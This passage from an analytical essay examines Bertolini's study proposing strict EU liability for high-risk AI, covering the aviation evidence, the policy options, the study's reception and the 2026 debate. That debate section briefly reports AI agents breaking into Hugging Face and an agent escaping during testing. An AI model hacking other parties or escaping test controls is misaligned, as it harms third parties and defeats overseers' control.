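Small firms may find it harder to pass this cost back to their suppliers. Bertolini wants the law to give whoever pays the victim an explicit right of recourse against others in the value chain. A clinic that keeps paying for the same fault would be better placed than any single patient to combine claims against the developer, negotiate a discount or switch to a competitor. But if it claimed under the revised Product Liability Directive, it would face the same argument over whether a missed lesion is a defect. Otherwise it would depend largely on its contract, and a large developer may be able to insist on terms that limit its own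 liability. Bertolini doesn't discuss such terms.

Bertolini also assumes that rational businesses will buy insurance, whereas the 2020 draft required it. With unlimited liability and no duty to insure, a small operator could go bankrupt after one serious accident and leave the victim unpaid. Since the rule is mainly meant to compensate victims, compulsory insurance seems worth keeping.

American aviation is a more extreme example of liability raising costs. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses in general aviation (civil flying outside the commercial airlines) rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90% and left pilots flying older planes, which increased the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which have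 more accidents. A fall in sales that large, over a decade that included a severe recession, probably had other causes too, and American litigation is a poor guide to Europe. Even so, stricter liability may have made people less safe in this case by discouraging them from buying newer technology.

### Does liability make anyone more careful?

Bertolini gives compensation priority over deterrence because he thinks liability has no measurable effect on product safety. He thinks reputation affects manufacturers faster. Boeing's share price fell after two crashes of its 737 MAX, long before any court could have ruled. He cites *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, in which the American law-and-economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that market forces and safety regulation already give makers of widely sold products strong reasons to be careful. But they also doubt that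 compensating victims through product liability is worth the legal costs, so Bertolini would have to show that his rule makes claims much cheaper.

Bertolini's main empirical evidence is a 1994 US law that protected makers of small aircraft from product liability claims. He says the number of accidents was "unaltered" 20 years later, which suggests that manufacturers hadn't become less careful. He cites Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), but their research doesn't support either point. The law ended a manufacturer's liability only when an aircraft reached 18 years of age, so manufacturers remained liable for newer planes. Accidents also fell, and in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok puts the reduction in the probability of an accident at about 13.6%.

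*Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, the 2008 working-paper version by Helland and Tabarrok, explains the method and gives a slightly lower estimate of 11%. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the US registry and compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law, controlling for age, model and year. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the same reduction. The effect disappeared when they tested an imaginary law passed in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant. The raw accident rates show little obvious change, which might explain why Bertolini thought nothing had happened.

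Helland and Tabarrok chose old aircraft because a manufacturer can do little to change the safety of a plane it built 18 years ago. Their results therefore reflect the behavior of owners and pilots, who flew less at night and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. This is evidence of moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It does not show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful.

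The proposed rule would create a moral hazard in the driving example but not the medical one, because a driver can watch the road while the car steers itself, whereas a patient can't affect how well software reads a scan. The driver would have less to lose by looking away, since the provider would pay even for the car. The possible exemption for total recklessness wouldn't cover ordinary inattention. The law could reduce compensation for careless drivers, but courts would then have to examine the driver's behaviour, which is the kind of litigation Bertolini wants to avoid.

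Bertolini also claims that economic theory favours fault-based rules for deterrence. But in the model that Helland and Tabarrok use, full strict liability gives manufacturers the right incentive to take care, and the weakness is in users' incentives. Bertolini's argument is also in tension with his warning that different national liability rules could lead firms to design different products. If liability affects design that much, it would be odd if it never affected safety. Compensation may still deserve priority, but the aviation evidence doesn't show that deterrence can be ignored.

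### How much the experts agree

Bertolini describes the expert consensus on strict liability as "absolute" and writes that five of the six expert reports prepared for EU institutions call for a separate, strict regime. However, his table shows only four that do: the 2019 report of the Commission's expert group on new technologies, a 2020 study by Parliament's research service, his own 2020 study, and a 2024 impact assessment by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker. The table marks the other two as not covering the question.

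All four reports that addressed strict liability supported it. This agreement is meaningful but limited, because one report is Bertolini's own and three were written for Parliament, which itself called for strict liability in October 2020. Bertolini also deliberately excludes academic publications, so the comparison omits critics such as Wagner.

The four reports don't all support Bertolini's version of the rule. According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, Hacker's assessment recommended broadening the scope of the AI Liability Directive, whereas Bertolini would narrow it to high-risk systems. Bertolini's table also lists disclosure duties and presumptions among Hacker's recommendations, but Bertolini considers most of these unnecessary once liability is strict.

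## The four policy options and how the study was received

Bertolini closes the study by comparing four options for the proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU could withdraw the proposal, adopt it unchanged, rewrite it as a fault-based rule for high-risk systems, or rewrite it as the strict liability rule he favours. For each option, he asks how it would divide liability rules between EU and national law, how well it would compensate victims and limit litigation, and how it would affect innovation.

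| Option | EU and national law | Compensation and litigation | Innovation | His ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | States develop divergent rules that later resist replacement | Little help for victims beyond what national law offers | Unpredictable liability delays adoption | Third |
| Adopt unchanged | The same divergence, plus an EU law that blocks a better one | Disclosure raises costs, and the presumptions help little | The same uncertainty | Last |
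| Fault-based rule | One self-contained rule for high-risk systems | Almost as good as strict liability | Firms can predict and insure the risk | Second |
| Strict rule | The most uniform result, especially by regulation | Most victims get paid, often without suing | The most predictable cost | First |

Bertolini ranks the options qualitatively, without estimating how many more victims would recover compensation under one than another, or what firms would pay. On innovation, he argues that the strict rule would give users confidence and make firms' costs predictable, but he doesn't weigh these benefits against larger liability bills. The three tests also overlap, since an option does better on each if courts would apply it predictably. The ranking therefore depends heavily on his belief that a rule for high-risk systems would be clear. Frequent disputes over which systems are high-risk would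 weaken his case on all three tests.

### Why the unchanged directive comes last

If the EU dropped the proposal, Bertolini expected liability to leave its agenda for a long time while lawmakers waited to see how the AI Act worked. National courts and parliaments would deal with accidents as they arose, some using ordinary fault rules and others the strict rules that certain countries have for hazardous activities or traffic. Some governments would favour victims and others innovative businesses, which would make it harder to agree on a common rule later. Liability rules could also affect which products companies build. Carmakers might build cars without a steering wheel if they always had to pay for accidents, but might not if owners had to pay even for the software's mistakes.

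He expected much the same under the unchanged directive, because it left national fault-based rules in place. Nannini (2025) points out in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the directive also let states keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims. In Bertolini's view, this option is worse because a weak EU law would stop lawmakers from considering a better one. On the day the study was published, MLex reported in *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) that he had judged the original 2022 proposal even worse than no legislation. His own wording is milder, and in his key findings he rejects both options without ranking them.

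The 1985 product liability directive partly supports this argument, since it lasted almost forty years despite the faults he lists. But Article 5 of the 2022 proposal would have required the Commission to review the new directive five years after the deadline for states to apply it, and to consider no-fault liability for some operators. The new directive might therefore have led slowly to the rule he wants. Judging which of the two options is worse means guessing whether one inadequate directive or 27 sets of national rules would be harder to replace.

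### The fault-based compromise

Bertolini's second choice is to take the presumed-fault rule that Parliament's 2020 draft applied to ordinary AI systems and apply it only to high-risk ones. The operator could avoid liability by proving that it had taken proper care, or that someone had activated the system without its knowledge despite reasonable precautions. The system's autonomy would not be a defence. As with the strict rule, he would prefer to make the provider and the deployer liable, and would use their duties under the AI Act to decide what each should have done.

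Under the 2020 wording, the operator must also pay for damage caused by an outsider who tampered with the system, if the victim can't trace the outsider or the outsider has no money. Bertolini likes this clause but would drop it if it caused too much opposition. He would delete the AI Liability Directive's presumption of causation and could accept its disclosure rules, which he thinks courts would seldom need.

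He says this version would achieve "almost comparable results" to strict liability, which seems too generous. If the clinic in the missed-lesion case had bought suitable software, followed the instructions and installed every update, it would owe the patient nothing. The developer could also avoid liability if its records showed that it had met its duties. Even good diagnostic software misses some lesions when nobody has been careless, and those are the cases where strict liability makes a difference. The fault-based rule would help patients much more when someone had been careless, because the party holding the records would have to prove it took care, instead of the patient having to prove a breach.

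In the guard-rail case, a court also could not simply look up the carmaker's duties in the AI Act. Article 2 exempts cars from most of the Act's requirements because separate EU legislation governs vehicle safety. Lawmakers would have to borrow the duties from that legislation or write new ones.

Bertolini offers the fault-based rule in case governments won't accept a strict one. He thinks either rule would meet less resistance than the directive did, because neither would interfere with general national law on fault. The governments' objections to the directive partly support him. According to Nannini, the disclosure orders caused the most discussion, and even sympathetic countries found the text too complex. A short strict rule would largely avoid both problems. But France doubted that the EU needed to add anything to national liability law, and Czechia pointed to the lack of court cases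 showing a need. Those objections apply just as much to a strict rule, and probably more, since it would change who pays.

Bertolini would prefer the strict rule to be a regulation, although he notes that this might require a different legal basis in the EU treaties. Failing that, he would accept a maximum-harmonisation directive, which member states could neither go beyond nor fall short of in their national laws.

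### How the study was received

Some early coverage presented Bertolini's opinion as Parliament's. Agence Europe's headline was *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*, although the article's first sentence attributes the study to the director of a research centre, working at the Legal Affairs Committee's request. MLex's headline called it an "EU Parliament study", which is accurate about the publisher but easy to misread. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, repeatedly described the strict rule as the European Parliament's proposal. Parliament had voted for strict liability in 2020, but it had not adopted this version, and its internal market committee had just called for the directive's rejection.

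Most of the response to the study was summary. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* lists the findings and the four options but doesn't assess them. Inside Privacy compares the study's proposal with the two directives, and its only judgement is that it was too early to predict whether others would support the proposal.

The French law firm DDG went further in its *Legal Analysis of the Study “Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability”* (2025), calling the argument "compelling" and warning that withdrawal without a replacement would leave a "regulatory vacuum". That is an odd reason to agree with Bertolini, who argues at length that general liability law already covers AI and that the problem is how unevenly it works. But he invites the confusion by writing in his key findings that withdrawal would leave the field "unregulated". Both law firms also repeat that liability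 would fall on the provider "and/or" the deployer, without asking how that fits with a single responsible operator.

Scholarly discussion of the study has also been limited. Nannini, in a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, cites it to support the claims that the EU had reversed its original strategy of putting liability first and that fragmented national rules are themselves a form of over-regulation. Neither claim is about whether strict liability would work better than the alternatives.

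### The withdrawal and the decision not to sue

By the time the study came out, the Commission had chosen the first option. The Official Journal's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published on 6 October, records that the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July, eight days before Parliament published the study. Bertolini still describes the withdrawal as under consideration. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a note on a private international law blog, traces the official reasons to the February work programme, so nothing suggests that the study influenced the decision. Bertolini's other three options all involved amending a pending proposal, so each would now need a new one from the Commission.

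Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in Parliament, went to the EU's General Court, complaining that the Commission had not answered requests for documents about its decision to withdraw the AI liability proposal, according to Euronews (2025). Parliament could also have asked the Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, but on 3 December 2025 its Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* mentions solid opposition from the centre-right.

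In the same October notice, the Commission also withdrew a proposal on patents that companies must license for technical standards, and most of the committee supported suing over that withdrawal. ip fray, a website on patent disputes, reports that the full Parliament then voted to sue by 334 to 294. Parliament had overwhelmingly supported the patent bill but was divided over AI liability.

The December vote on a lawsuit doesn't show what the committee thought of the study it had requested. A member who agreed with the whole study could reasonably have voted against suing, because a win would have brought back the 2022 text, which Bertolini ranks last, and the governments that had blocked it could have kept blocking it.

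### Liability returns to Parliament in 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, brought liability for AI back into debate. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says several members of Parliament saw a gap in the law because neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when an AI company's experiments caused harm.

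According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), lawmakers called for the directive's revival in parliamentary question E-10-2026-003743. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal a "big mistake" in a later plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October. In the same debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the law would hold a manufacturer liable if its phone charger exploded in someone's house, and asked why AI companies should get away with more.

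Van Sparrentak's comparison understates what the EU has already done. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the maker of defective software will be in much the same legal position as the maker of a defective charger. The practical difference is that an exploded charger is obviously defective, whereas the patient with the missed lesion has to argue over whether the software was defective.

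Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the Socialists and Greens were living on a "different planet". Stanciuc reports her argument that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Soares reports a strong reply from Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on that Act. He says its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and victims still have trouble proving fault and causation. According to Nannini, Benifei and Axel Voss had also told the Commission in April 2025 that negotiators removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. If so, the AI Act is a poor substitute for the directive, because its negotiators expected to have both.

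Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, made a narrower defence than Kokalari's. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but governments showed "big reluctance" and nobody expected an agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability, but he did not say that victims have all the help they need. Centre-right members also took different positions. Voss, from the same political group as Kokalari, used the debate to propose an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

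Soares's account of the debate doesn't mention Bertolini's study. The further reading on the European Parliament's page tracking the file includes the 2024 impact assessment but not his study. The agent incidents are enough to explain the renewed interest, even if the study played no part.

The 2026 demands also differ from Bertolini's proposal. According to Stanciuc, Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers AI testing and development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Bertolini's rule covers high-risk systems that a business uses to offer a product or service. An agent that escapes during a test isn't part of such an offer, and a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk under the AI Act just because it can hack. Reviving the directive in response to the Hugging Face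 break-in would therefore mean widening his rule considerably. The 2024 impact assessment, which recommended covering general-purpose AI and software more broadly, is closer to what these politicians are asking for.

### Have national laws started to diverge?

Bertolini forecast that the EU would neglect liability for a long time, and so far he has been partly right. Politicians returned to the subject within fifteen months, but the Commission was still defending its withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. In the meantime, national law governs fault-based claims over AI, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026.

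Italy provides the best evidence for his other forecast, that states would write their own rules. The AI bill he cited became Law No. 132 in September 2025, and it deals with liability more directly than his description suggested. Article 24 delegates power to the government to protect injured people in civil liability cases, including through special rules on the burden of proof, and requires it to consider the AI Act's risk classes. This overlaps with the withdrawn directive but applies only in Italy. The law doesn't yet prove fragmentation, which depends on how the government uses this power and whether other states do something similar. It is still a much better example of what Bertolini predicted than the German law on self-driving cars, which predates the dispute.

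The revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, limits differences between national laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and, as Nannini notes, it forbids national provisions that diverge from its own. Among the exceptions, Article 18 lets states deny producers the development-risk defence for certain products if they can justify doing so in the public interest. The maker of the diagnostic software might therefore escape liability for an undiscoverable flaw in one country but have to pay for it in another. Larger differences may come from the courts, which have yet to decide what counts as "excessive difficulties" or a "likely" defect. Experience with the 1985 directive suggests that such differences will emerge, though they will take years to appear.

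### What the AI Act's delay means for the proposal

Bertolini tied his rule to the AI Act's high-risk class so that the two laws would work together. In July 2026, an amending law known as the AI omnibus postponed the duties for that class. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, so it applies to most diagnostic software.

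The delay need not postpone a strict liability rule, because such a rule depends on a system's class and not on whether anyone broke a duty. The EU is unlikely to have one in force before 2028 anyway. The revised Product Liability Directive took just over four years to get from proposal to application, and at that pace a rule proposed in January 2027 would apply from about spring 2031.

The fault-based version depends more on when the AI Act's duties apply. It uses those duties to decide whether a provider or deployer took enough care, so it can't work as designed until they apply. Both versions also lose some of the experience Bertolini was relying on, because courts and insurers will have few real cases showing which systems count as high-risk until companies have to classify their systems and document the result.

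Bertolini treats lawmakers' ability to revise the high-risk class mainly as an advantage, and suggests that liability considerations could play a role in that debate. But it is also a risk, as seen in the 2026 omnibus, which changed the Act largely to make it easier for businesses to comply. If lawmakers later shortened the high-risk list for the same reason, people harmed by the systems they removed would also lose their right to compensation without proof of fault.
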